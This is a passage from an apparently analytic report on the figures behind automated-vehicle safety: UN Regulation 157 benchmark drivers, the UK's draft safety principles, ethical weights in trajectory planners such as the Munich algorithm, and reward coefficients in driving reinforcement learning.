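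The binding cut-in rule uses simpler arithmetic and a later starting point, when the intruding car's front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that point is greater than

v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the closing speed. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s² and the second for delay. The rule applies if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s. At a closing speed of 10 m/s the threshold is 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m, so the system must cope with a cut-in at 12 m. If the drafters had written 0.40 s, the threshold would be 12.3 m and the rule would not cover that cut-in.

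### Where the figures came from, and whether they describe a careful driver

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) point out in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* that the regulation gives no source or reason for Model 1's values. They refer readers to a 2022 document from JAMA, the Japanese carmakers' association, for some of the background. Model 2 comes from Mattas and colleagues, who tested both models on everyday German motorway traffic. Olleja and colleagues found no earlier test of either model on near-crashes.

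The researchers tested the models on 38 cut-ins from SHRP2, a study that recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers on their ordinary journeys. In each cut-in, the real driver had braked and avoided a crash. The researchers removed that braking from the recording, substituted each model's response, and compared the results. If the driver had not reacted, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

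Model 1 braked in 34 events and was later than the human in 27 of them, with a median delay of half a second across the 34. It crashed in three events where ordinary drivers had avoided crashing, all of which involved the other car moving across quickly. Model 1 responds only to how far the car has moved, not how fast, and then waits 1.15 s regardless of urgency. Model 2 never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, five times by more than two seconds. It also braked once for a car two lanes away.

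The sample is 38 events from one country, and it excludes drivers who swerved or were distracted. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the sample was probably no more careful than average. If so, the result is worse for Model 1, because a competent and careful driver should have reacted sooner than these drivers did. A vehicle could meet the Model 1 standard and still have crashes that an average driver would avoid. Model 2 may be too strict, failing vehicles for crashes that no human could have prevented.

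### Standards in words

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles, framed so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and will make British roads safer overall. Ministers must have particular regard to the statement when they decide whether a vehicle may drive itself. The Act contains no reaction times. The Department for Transport published a draft of the statement for consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), in June.

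Under the draft's ten principles, vehicles should maintain "safe margins" in bad weather, be considerate around children, older adults and disabled people, and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. These are value commitments in nearly their original form. They cover much that the UN's simulated driver doesn't, such as consideration, but they don't specify any distances.

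Some respondents asked for a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but the department declined to set one. Early deployments will be too small to give statistically meaningful results, a fair benchmark is hard to choose because risk varies with the type of road, and collision figures arrive only after ministers have had to decide. These are good reasons not to set a target for outcomes, but much weaker reasons not to fix a control parameter or a benchmark reaction time, which a tester can check in simulation or on a track before the vehicle carries anyone.

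The department relies on observed behaviour instead. British driving-test officials and vehicle certifiers have adapted the driving examiner's assessment framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch approval authority defines its careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. The draft also covers which drivers to learn from, a problem that arose in attempts to calibrate RSS. Under the draft, if a developer uses human data, the drivers should be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. This would exclude habitual tailgaters if tailgating counts as breaking the rules.

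The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The transport-technology association ITS UK supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) reports that the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027. Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary papers, gives late 2027 as the date for the full regulatory framework.

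The UN moved in the same direction in June 2026, when its vehicle-regulation forum approved rules for automated driving systems in general, not only lane keeping. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main requirements: an audited safety management system, credible test methods, monitoring after deployment and onboard data recording. The manufacturer must also present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. According to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on these requirements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

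The new rules keep the competent and careful driver as a "general concept". Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* asks manufacturers to explain how they apply it. Manufacturers may simulate a reference driver, assess behaviour, or combine methods, and the guidance does not favour any of these approaches. One company may therefore measure its system against something like Model 1 and another against a driving examiner.

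The rules exist in two versions because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. Draft Regulation 185, the version for countries that issue type approvals, is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives those countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

IEEE 2846, a voluntary engineering standard published in 2022, lists the assumptions that a developer's safety model must make about other road users in common situations, such as how hard the car ahead may brake or how fast a pedestrian may move. It leaves the values to the developer. For example, the model must include a maximum braking rate for the car ahead (b_max in RSS), but either 7 m/s² or 12 m/s² would satisfy the standard.

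### Tying a number to a principle

If developers choose the numbers, someone must be able to check their reasons. In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander propose extending the safety case to ethics. A safety case is a kind of assurance case, which breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each.

British safety law requires developers to reduce a system's overall risk to as low as reasonably practicable. Several designs can meet that test and still expose different people to danger. *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* (2018) describes a hypothetical vehicle that has fewer collisions than a human driver but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it can't avoid hitting someone. Total harm falls, but small people bear a larger share of it. Choosing between such designs is an ethical decision, and developers have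 had no established way to record it.

Menon and Alexander link principle to design through risk profiles, which set out the risks a developer will reduce first. They describe ten. A developer using the "severity" profile starts with rare disasters, while one using the "likelihood" profile starts with frequent minor crashes. "Fairness in improvement" means giving every group a similar gain over human driving, whereas "fairness in outcome" means reducing the highest risks first, which usually favours pedestrians and cyclists.

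To justify the detection threshold in the "take care around pedestrians" example, the developer would first state the principle that the vehicle should protect the people most exposed to harm, and argue that it fits local law and social norms. Next, the developer would select fairness in outcome as the profile. This leads to a design requirement that the car treat an object as a person at 20% confidence instead of 50%, and the developer accepts more needless braking. Test results then have to show that the car misses fewer pedestrians and that the extra braking stays within a stated limit. Finally, the developer must look for later changes that would undermine the result, such as a retrained detector whose confidence scores may differ, so that the 20% threshold no longer detects the same people. A separate claim covers the engineers' own conduct, with audit records as evidence.

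An argument of this kind can show that somebody made the choice deliberately, what they gave up and who bears the added risk. An inspector can trace the 20% back to the principle behind it, or trace the principle forward to every parameter that serves it. The inspector can also see when a parameter has no principle behind it or a principle has no parameter that serves it.

The exercise can't establish that the principle is a good one. Menon and Alexander deliberately let developers record selfish motives, such as not wanting to be the first company whose car injures a child, although the developer must still defend the resulting behaviour as acceptable. Fairness in outcome also doesn't imply 20% rather than 15% or 25%. If the argument is equally convincing with a different number, it supports the direction of the choice but not the value, which only the test evidence and the stated limit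 on needless braking can narrow further. Menon and Alexander left a working case study for future research, so their paper doesn't show whether the exercise changes what engineers build.

### Who should choose the numbers

The main argument for fixing these numbers in regulation is that every manufacturer then faces the same test. A company that chooses its own benchmark driver has a commercial reason to pick one with slow reactions, and the cut-in case shows that a tenth of a second can be enough to excuse a crash. Fixed values also let the public know what it has been promised. When the UK government earlier proposed "competent and careful" as its standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against, and many asked what the phrase meant for an automated vehicle.

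People who want developers to set the numbers can cite Regulation 157 as evidence. Its figures cover only three situations on roads without pedestrians, and one of its two driver models appears to be less competent than the public. City driving would need far more figures, many dependent on local habits. Errors in an international regulation are also slow to correct, while a developer can update a safety case as soon as it has better evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary, presents the UN's new rules as a choice of safety cases over a single bright-line measure. Countries can still add their own detail, and China's representative told the UN working party that China's national regulation would do so.

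The case for fixed numbers seems strongest where the situation is narrow and the physics is well understood, as in a motorway cut-in, and weakest for qualities such as consideration towards a hesitant pedestrian. But Olleja and colleagues could find the fault in Model 1 only because the UN had published the model's values. Outsiders can't run the same test on a benchmark that a manufacturer shows only to the approval authority. Regulators who let developers choose the numbers could still require them to publish the delay, the braking level and the assumptions about other road users, along with the cases where a small change would reverse the verdict.

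## Ethical principles as weights in a planner's cost function

A regulator can use a benchmark driver like the ones in Regulation 157 to decide whether an automated car should have avoided a crash, but the benchmark gives a planner no basis for choosing between two trajectories that both avoid a crash while putting different people at risk. Several groups of engineers have tried to build that choice into the cost function, using terms borrowed from moral philosophy.

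### Duties as constraints, consequences as costs

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, matched consequentialism to cost functions and deontology to constraints, both of which control engineers already used. Consequentialists judge an action by its results and accept a loss in one place for a larger gain in another, and a cost function works the same way. Deontologists hold that some duties apply whatever the results, and a constraint works like such a duty.

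They considered putting everything into the costs and decided against it. If a crash were unavoidable, a car that minimized expected injury would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, since the first is more likely to survive. Riders would then have a reason not to wear helmets. The car would also need information that its sensors can't reliably provide, such as which way a cyclist is facing.

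Gerdes and Thornton give the car duties to avoid collisions rather than having it estimate injuries. Avoiding pedestrians and cyclists comes first, then other vehicles, then everything else. When no trajectory satisfies all three duties, larger penalties for violating the higher-priority ones preserve this order. The car might therefore wreck itself to spare a pedestrian a minor injury. Gerdes and Thornton think society may accept such outcomes in return for cars that clearly put human life first.

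They treat traffic laws as costs because human drivers do. In their simulation, an obstacle blocks one lane of a two-lane road. If the lane lines are hard constraints, the car stays stopped behind the obstacle and blocks everyone behind it. If the lines are costs, the car passes on the left where passing is allowed and nobody is coming. Where the view ahead is poor, designers can give the shoulder a lower cost than the oncoming lane.

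Gerdes and Thornton suggest using virtue ethics, the tradition concerned with good character, to set the weights. An automated taxi might put more weight on comfort, as a good chauffeur would, and an automated ambulance might keep a wider margin from pedestrians, following the doctor's oath to do no harm. An engineer can tell from these analogies which weight to raise, but not by how much.

Thornton's dissertation, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), tested the approach on a real car, on an obstructed road with a double yellow line. It also applied an adapted form of value sensitive design, a method for connecting human values to engineering specifications over repeated rounds of design, to a pedestrian crossing. *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, by Thornton, Lewis and colleagues, describes the first round, in which something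 blocks the car's view of the crossing. The controller estimates the probability that somebody is crossing and sets the car's acceleration accordingly. The team tested it on a closed course, and the dissertation adds a second round. Autoware's crosswalk module assumes a fixed speed for hidden pedestrians, whereas using a probability lets the car adjust how much it slows down, though someone still has to decide how much delay a 5% chance of a pedestrian justifies.

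### What the European experts recommended

In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) gave the European Commission 20 recommendations, two of which directly concern how a planner distributes risk. The fifth is that vehicles may have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same level of protection as other road users. The sixth concerns unavoidable crashes, which public debate often treats as a question of whom the car should kill. Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues thought it might be impossible to regulate a car's exact behaviour in these crashes, but would accept it as ethical if it "emerges organically from a continuous statistical distribution of risk" that aims at safer roads and equality between categories of road users.

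Weighting ethical principles in a planner's cost function moves the ethical choice from the last second before a crash to ordinary driving. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives the example of a car travelling between a truck and a cyclist. Moving towards the truck shifts risk to the car's passengers, and moving away shifts it to the cyclist, so any position in the lane divides the risk between them.

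### How the Munich planner estimates risk

At the Technical University of Munich (TUM), Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner on the European recommendations and published its code. It works in four steps:

1. It generates many possible trajectories and calculates the risk that each one poses to every road user.
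2. It sorts them into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above the maximum acceptable risk, and valid.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the best level available.
4. It carries out the cheapest one for a single time step, then starts again.

Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, R = p × H. A neural network predicts where each road user will be over the next two seconds, with a spread of uncertainty around the most likely position. The planner then finds p by calculating how much of that spread overlaps with the space the car will occupy.

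The harm to road user A in a collision with B depends on how abruptly A's velocity changes:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. If a 1,500 kg car at 14 m/s hits a cyclist from behind, and she weighs 90 kg with her bicycle and is riding at 5 m/s, her speed changes by 8.5 m/s and the car's by 0.5 m/s. The second formula converts the change in speed into a number between 0 and 1. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted its coefficients to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and people without protection. One coefficient, c_area, depends on where the impact occurs.

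H is the probability of at least a serious injury, so a death and a broken thigh count the same. Geisslinger and colleagues chose this definition because they did not want to rank death against lifelong disability. They also left out age and gender, as ethics committees require. An old man and a young one hit at the same speed therefore have the same H, though the old man is likely to be hurt worse. Under the British draft principles, by contrast, vehicles should be considerate around older adults.

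For each person, the planner uses only the single highest risk over the whole trajectory. Half a second close to a cyclist can therefore count the same as two seconds.

The maximum acceptable risk works as a constraint. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it, the car stays behind as long as that is a valid option. When no valid trajectory exists, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and compares the remaining trajectories on risk alone. Geisslinger and colleagues want society to choose the limit, and point out that speed limits already trade risk against traffic flow. The limit applies to each trajectory, so risk still accumulates over a journey. A one-in-a-million risk of serious injury in every two-second stretch would add up to about one serious injury every 560 hours, so the limit would have to be much lower or the car would have to stay well below it most of the time.

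### Four principles in one sum

For valid trajectories, the planner adds costs for comfort and mobility to a risk cost:

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

Each J stands for a principle, and each w is a weight.

- **Total risk:** J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_n) / n, the average risk over all n road users. Minimizing it is the consequentialist part of the formula.
- **Equality:** J_E is the average difference in risk, |R_i − R_j|, over all pairs of road users.
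- **Worst-off:** J_M = (H_max)^γ, where H_max is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer and γ is at least 1. This principle comes from John Rawls's theory of justice and ignores how likely the harm is.
- **Responsibility:** J_R = Σ r_i R_i, where r_i is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. It reduces the weight of a person's risk in the first term if that person helped to create the danger.

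A road user can acquire responsibility by breaking a traffic rule, by having had room to avoid the danger (as the rear driver usually has in a rear-end collision), or by driving a heavy vehicle. The term is partly meant to discourage pedestrians from stepping out because they know the car will stop. Geisslinger and colleagues keep r_i below 1 so that everyone's risk retains some weight, and they say that the planner never seeks to raise a responsible person's risk without benefit to others. The printed formula doesn't guarantee this, because J_B divides by the number of road users and J_R doesn't. With two road users and r = 0.6 for one of them, that person's risk would have a weight of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so raising it would lower the planner's cost. J_R presumably should also be divided by the number of road users.

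The formula also departs from the European recommendations in two places. Bonnefon and colleagues called for statistical equality between categories of road users, whereas J_E compares the individuals in a given scene. Geisslinger and colleagues cite the European experts' "culture of responsibility" in support of J_R, but the experts used that phrase about the people who design and use automated vehicles. None of their 20 recommendations was to give less protection to a pedestrian who breaks a rule, and the fifth was that vehicles should adapt to vulnerable people instead of requiring them to adapt.

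### Passing a cyclist

The following example uses invented risks to show how the terms interact. Neither the example nor its conclusions come from Geisslinger and colleagues. A car overtaking a cyclist can pass close to her or swing wide, nearer to oncoming traffic.

| | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the ego vehicle | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| J_B (total risk) | 0.0055 | 0.0060 |
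| J_E (equality) | 0.0090 | 0 |

On total risk alone, the planner takes the close pass, which leaves the cyclist with ten times the risk of the people in the car. The equality term makes the close pass more expensive, and the choice reverses when

0.009 w_E > 0.0005 w_B, or w_E > 0.056 w_B

An equality weight just over one-eighteenth of the total-risk weight is therefore enough to protect the cyclist. If she had broken a rule and the planner set her responsibility at 0.5 (with J_R averaged like J_B), the equality weight would have to be three times as high.

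Equally weighted principles still have unequal influence. J_B and J_E are made of risks, which are small because collisions are unlikely, whereas J_M uses harm without multiplying it by a probability. Suppose the car must speed up a little for the wide pass, so that the greatest possible harm rises from 0.50 to 0.52 while the risks stay as they are in the table. With every weight and γ set to 1, the close pass costs 0.5145 and the wide pass 0.5260. The car takes the close pass because a slightly worse injury in an improbable collision outweighs the other two principles combined. Geisslinger and colleagues added the exponent γ to correct for the missing probability, since a higher power makes a number between 0 and 1 smaller. The choice of γ decides how much room the cyclist gets here, because the car still takes the close pass at γ = 4 but takes the wide pass at γ = 5.

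The equality term can also reward the planner for making somebody worse off. If a trajectory raises the safest person's risk slightly and leaves everyone else's unchanged, J_E falls by twice as much as J_B rises, however many people are present. When w_E is more than half of w_B, as it is with equal weights, the total weighted cost therefore falls although nobody is safer. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. A designer could avoid the problem by keeping w_E below half of w_B, which would still leave plenty of room to protect the cyclist in this example.

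Averaging creates a further problem. Suppose the car can cut the cyclist's risk from 0.010 to 0.006 without changing its own. If nobody else is around, J_B falls by 0.002. If 20 people are on the pavement at almost no risk, it falls by only 0.00018, and the change in J_E shrinks in the same proportion. The costs of delay and discomfort don't shrink, so J_B and J_E give the cyclist less protection on a busy street than on an empty one. Geisslinger and colleagues used averages so that each term's range would not depend on the number of road users, but a commitment to protect cyclists doesn't weaken when more people are nearby.

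### The test in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some written to be dangerous. The ethical planner weighted all its principles equally. The selfish planner minimized only the automated vehicle's own risk, and the standard planner did not account for risk.

Most of the calculated risks were close to zero, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical planner posed much lower risks to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, than the selfish one did. The automated vehicle's own risk was similar under both. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than people in vehicles, because a collision does them more harm.

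The ethical planner minimized the same calculated risks that the researchers then used to judge it, which makes these results less surprising. Harm in the simulated accidents is a more independent check. The ethical planner still did better than the selfish planner for pedestrians and cyclists, but harm to other road users as a whole was similar under both. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

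The simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so a cyclist could not wobble or brake when the car came too close. The researchers switched off the responsibility term for this reason, so the test provides no evidence about the most contested of the four principles.

They did not propose final values for the weights or the maximum acceptable risk, which they thought should come from a social consensus and might differ between countries. Geisslinger's dissertation later used weights from a survey experiment. Poszler, the ethicist on the team, later proposed a broader decision model, with a list of value-laden terms that still need technical definitions. TUM (2023) announced plans to test the software on the road in its research vehicle, EDGAR.

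### Criticisms and successors

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) responded to this line of work in the journal that had published the planner. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an objection from the debate: the planner takes some principles out of context, and they can conflict. In the cyclist example, total risk favours one trajectory and equality favours the other. Geisslinger and colleagues intended the principles to balance one another because they held that no single principle is enough. That is a reasonable reply to the objection about conflict, but the balance then depends on the weights, which they left open. They also concede that a planner can't judge responsibility well, because it can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life.

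Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner estimates every risk from the automated car's point of view. If the car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, its planner may calculate that the gap is safe, but the other driver doesn't know the car is there and could easily move into its path. Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner therefore also estimates how uncertain other road users are about what the car will do. It can minimize the car's risk, everyone else's risk estimated from their point of view, or the average of the two, called collective risk.

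In 683 simulated scenarios of merging, turning and highway driving, minimizing collective risk cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with minimizing only the car's own risk, and raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. A purely altruistic setting did worst overall, because it put the car at considerable risk without making others much safer than the collective setting did. The car merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict it well and waited for a larger one when they couldn't. A planner that uses only distances and speeds would treat both cases alike, although most people would expect a careful driver to consider whether other drivers have seen her.

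Here too, other traffic did not react to the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues also had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models that estimate it are still at an early stage. They used the same prediction network as the Munich team and found that its forecasts were often physically impossible and, in the first moments, overconfident, so they substituted a simpler forecast whenever this happened. Since every risk in the Munich planner is calculated from that network's collision probabilities, a bad forecast can change who bears the risk even when the weights match what society wanted.

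Other researchers doubt that an ethical commitment should be expressed as a sum of risks. Németh (2023) warns in *Coordinated Control Design for Ethical Maneuvering of Autonomous Vehicles* that principles built directly into a controller are hard to reconcile in complex traffic. He draws on Protestant ethics for his own design, which is meant to earn trust through clear rules and predictable movement. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) evaluates trajectories against the reasons of the people they affect. These people include drivers, cyclists, pedestrians and policymakers, who may rank safety, legality and efficiency differently.

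Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, agrees that the distribution of risk matters as well as the total number of crashes, but argues that in a crash scenario the car should brake by default and not swerve. This rule would leave fewer choices to the weights in an emergency. It would not determine how close to pass a cyclist in ordinary driving, where the Munich planner's terms have most of their effect.

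*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) takes the total-risk and equality terms from planning and uses them as costs while a system learns to drive. It compares this "ethical" mode with a "selfish" one that counts only the risk to the ego vehicle.

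## Reward coefficients and driving scores as training targets

The Munich planner applies its weights every time it compares trajectories, so a designer who dislikes a choice can change a weight and run the scene again. In reinforcement learning, the weights are coefficients in a reward function, and they shape the car's behavior during training, before it reaches the road. Whether developers set these coefficients by hand or take them from a public benchmark, they determine how much harm the car may risk for a given amount of progress.

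### How many trips a crash costs

Suppose a car earns 1 for completing a trip and 0 for staying parked. If it crashes halfway, it keeps 0.5 for the distance covered and loses a penalty c. If p is the probability of completing a trip, driving and parking earn the same when

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (0.5 − c) = 0

which rearranges to

p / (1 − p) = c − 0.5

The left side is the number of completed trips per crash. Adding the half trip that ends in the crash gives c trip lengths. A car that crashes less often than once every c trip lengths therefore gets more reward by driving than by staying parked. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) calls this break-even risk the indifference point and uses it to test published reward functions.

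With a penalty of 10, one crash cancels out ten completed trips. If trips are 10 km long, driving earns more than parking for any car that covers more than 100 km per crash. The estimates that Knox and colleagues use imply roughly 2,000 km per police-reported crash for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, and roughly 75,000 km for a sober one. The penalty would have to be about 7,500 for parking to score better whenever a car crashes more often than the sober teenager. If c is below 0.5, even a trip that is certain to end in a crash earns more than parking.

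Real reward functions have more terms, so the general formula uses the total reward for each outcome:

trip lengths per crash = (parked − crashed) / (completed − parked) + 0.5

Designers often subtract from the reward for every moment that passes, to discourage dawdling, so a car that stays still loses reward too. Isele and colleagues trained a car to cross junctions with a reward of 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. With a limit of 20 seconds, a car that never moves scores −1. A crossing that takes four seconds scores 0.8, and one that ends in a crash scores −10.1, so crossing and waiting score the same on average at one crash per 5.6 crossings. At junctions with a blocked view, the limit was 60 seconds, so a car that never moves scores −3. If a successful crossing still takes four seconds, the break-even point becomes one crash per 2.4 crossings.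 Where the car can see less, crossing can therefore cause more than twice as many crashes before waiting scores better, because of a time limit that has no obvious connection with safety.

### What published rewards tolerated

Knox and colleagues, most of them at Bosch or the University of Texas at Austin, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, the latest from 2020. They studied ten in detail, and nine of those gave enough information to compare a trip that ends in a crash halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher total. The other two broke even at about 0.1 km and 1 km per crash. None of the nine required safer driving than a drunk teenager's, and even the strictest still made driving worthwhile for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as one. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where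 a crash hurts nobody.)

The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave one point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 for total collision damage, so wrecking the car cancelled out only 0.02 mm of progress. Another project subtracted 100 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian but added the car's speed in km/h every tenth of a second, so at 60 km/h the speed reward offset the penalty in a sixth of a second.

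In all nine cases a completed trip earned more than a crashed one, and a crash usually ended the trip and the chance to earn more. A car that could reliably finish would therefore learn to finish rather than crash. The ranking matters when the car can't reliably finish, for instance in thick fog. A careful driver might then stay at home, but these reward functions made setting off the better choice. The totals leave out discounting, which nearly all the projects used in training to make later rewards count for less. With a typical discount of 1% per tenth of a second, a crash ten seconds away counts only 37% as much as an immediate one.

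Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions. All eight had adjusted the terms or weights by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Weights found this way suit the team's learning algorithm and training time, and nobody has to state how many crashes a trip is worth. Only one of the ten papers described its reward and training setup thoroughly enough for an outsider to work out that number from the paper alone.

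### Rewarding habits instead of outcomes

A car that is rewarded only for arriving gets very little guidance early in training, because it almost never arrives. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found reward shaping in 13 of the 19 papers. The designers rewarded cars for overtaking and keeping away from other vehicles, and penalized them for changing lanes, leaving the centre of the lane, steering away from straight ahead and, in one case, having the turn signal on.

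Each of these habits is sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a driver who is weaving. In the racing game, the designers reported that their car did not take the best line through bends because the reward had taught it to always try to stay in the middle of the track. By contrast, a term that measures an outcome people care about, such as fuel cost, can conflict with safety without doing harm if its weight is right, because the car then improves its total reward by using extra fuel to avoid a collision.

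Some ways of shaping rewards do not change which behaviour is best. The best known, published by Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999, assigns each situation a "potential", which might be higher nearer the destination. The car gains reward when the potential rises and loses the same amount when it falls, so driving in circles adds no net reward. Knox and colleagues studied ten papers in detail, eight of which used shaping. None of the eight discussed a guarantee that the best behaviour would stay the same, or identified which terms were shaping and which were the real goal.

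Measuring outcomes is also difficult. The indifference calculation gives half a trip half the value of a whole one, so a taxi service that always drops its passengers off halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its bookings and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues say they would much prefer the second service for their own commutes.

### Whether heavy penalties stop a car from learning

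Developers have a practical reason for small crash penalties. If a car that is still learning crashes on one trip in ten, a penalty of c = 7,500 gives it an average reward of about −749 per trip, so it correctly learns to stay parked and never improves. With c = 5, its average reward is 0.45 per trip, so it keeps practising.

Knox and colleagues reply that this is a training problem and shouldn't determine the car's final training objective. A developer could start with a car that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. The penalty has to rise anyway, because a fixed penalty has less influence as crashes become rare. At c = 5, a car that crashes on one trip in a hundred already earns 0.945 of a possible 1, so becoming safer can add little to its reward.

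The objection has also weakened since 2021, because developers now commonly begin training with imitation of human drivers, the first of these remedies. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem without imitation. Its system chooses from a fixed list of 16,384 four-second trajectories and, during training, receives a score for each one in every recorded scene, so it can learn that a trajectory leads to a crash without trying it.

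Someone still has to choose the final value of c. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, which makes the exchange rate explicit. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a 10 km trip is worth $10 (an invented figure), a reward that counted death as the only harm would break even at one death per 1.16 million trips, or 11.6 million km. At 50 km/h, the American human rate of about one fatal accident per million hours is one per 50 million km. So even with an official value of life, the reward would make driving worthwhile at more than four times the human rate, although counting injuries and damage would tighten the limit. A commitment to be at least as safe as a careful human driver, like the one in the British Act, is therefore stricter than this kind of cost-benefit calculation and needs a separate condition.

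### What later reviews found

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found many of the same faults. A large group of papers used a flat collision penalty, which was the same for a low-speed scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. The penalty's effect depended on its size relative to the other terms. Nine papers left out comfort, and two penalized hard braking, which a car sometimes needs to avoid a crash. Some versions of the progress reward increased with speed or distance regardless of direction, so the car could collect it by driving away from its destination.

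Abouelazm and colleagues also repeat the warning that if the penalty for making no progress keeps growing, a car stuck behind an obstacle may get a higher reward for hitting it than for waiting. They recommend combining a collision penalty that reflects severity with a continuous term for risky driving, such as a short time to collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety could clearly define safety for this term, but they knew of no leading reinforcement-learning system that used it. In the longer term, they want rewards that account for context and can resolve conflicts between goals, which is the purpose of ranked rules.

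*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed about 100 papers that used CARLA. Collision penalties, speed control and distance from the lane centre were among the most common reward terms, so many reward functions still encouraged the lane-centring that had spoiled the racing car's line. A count of terms doesn't give their sizes, so it can't show how many of the newer reward functions would still rank a crash above staying parked.

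### A benchmark score as the reward

Many developers now train on a score that somebody else designed for comparing finished planners. NAVSIM, a public benchmark, takes moments from recorded drives and asks a planner for a four-second trajectory. It then simulates the car following that trajectory while everyone else moves as they did in the recording. The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), which Tian, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAlign-VLA*, write as

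PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

- NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and otherwise 0.
- DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it leaves it.
- EP is the car's progress on a scale from 0 to 1, judged against a reference planner.
- TTC is 1 if the time to collision stays long enough and 0 if it doesn't.
- C is 1 if acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and turning stay within comfort limits, and otherwise 0.

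NC and DAC work as gates, because a zero in either makes the whole score zero. The other three are weighed against one another, and a near miss lowers the score as much as making no progress. A car that makes full progress but fails the time-to-collision test scores 7/12, or 0.58, the same as a car that passes the test but makes no progress.

A planner trained to maximize its average score can still accept gate violations in exchange for progress, even though the gates look absolute. If it causes a collision with another road user in five scenes out of twelve and drives perfectly in the other seven, it averages 7/12, the same as a car that makes no progress in any scene. More realistically, suppose it can make 90% of the available progress with no risk, for a score of 0.958, or all of it with some chance of a collision. The riskier plan has the higher average as long as that chance is below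 4.2% per four seconds of driving.

Other developers have changed the weights. The reward for Qwen-Drive, a planner that learns from camera images and language, gives progress a weight of 6 and time to collision a weight of 4. The reward for Plan-R1, which was developed on the nuPlan benchmark, gives them weights of 1 and 5. For Qwen-Drive, a near miss lowers the reward two-thirds as much as losing all progress, and for Plan-R1 five times as much, though both sets of developers would presumably say that their planner puts safety first.

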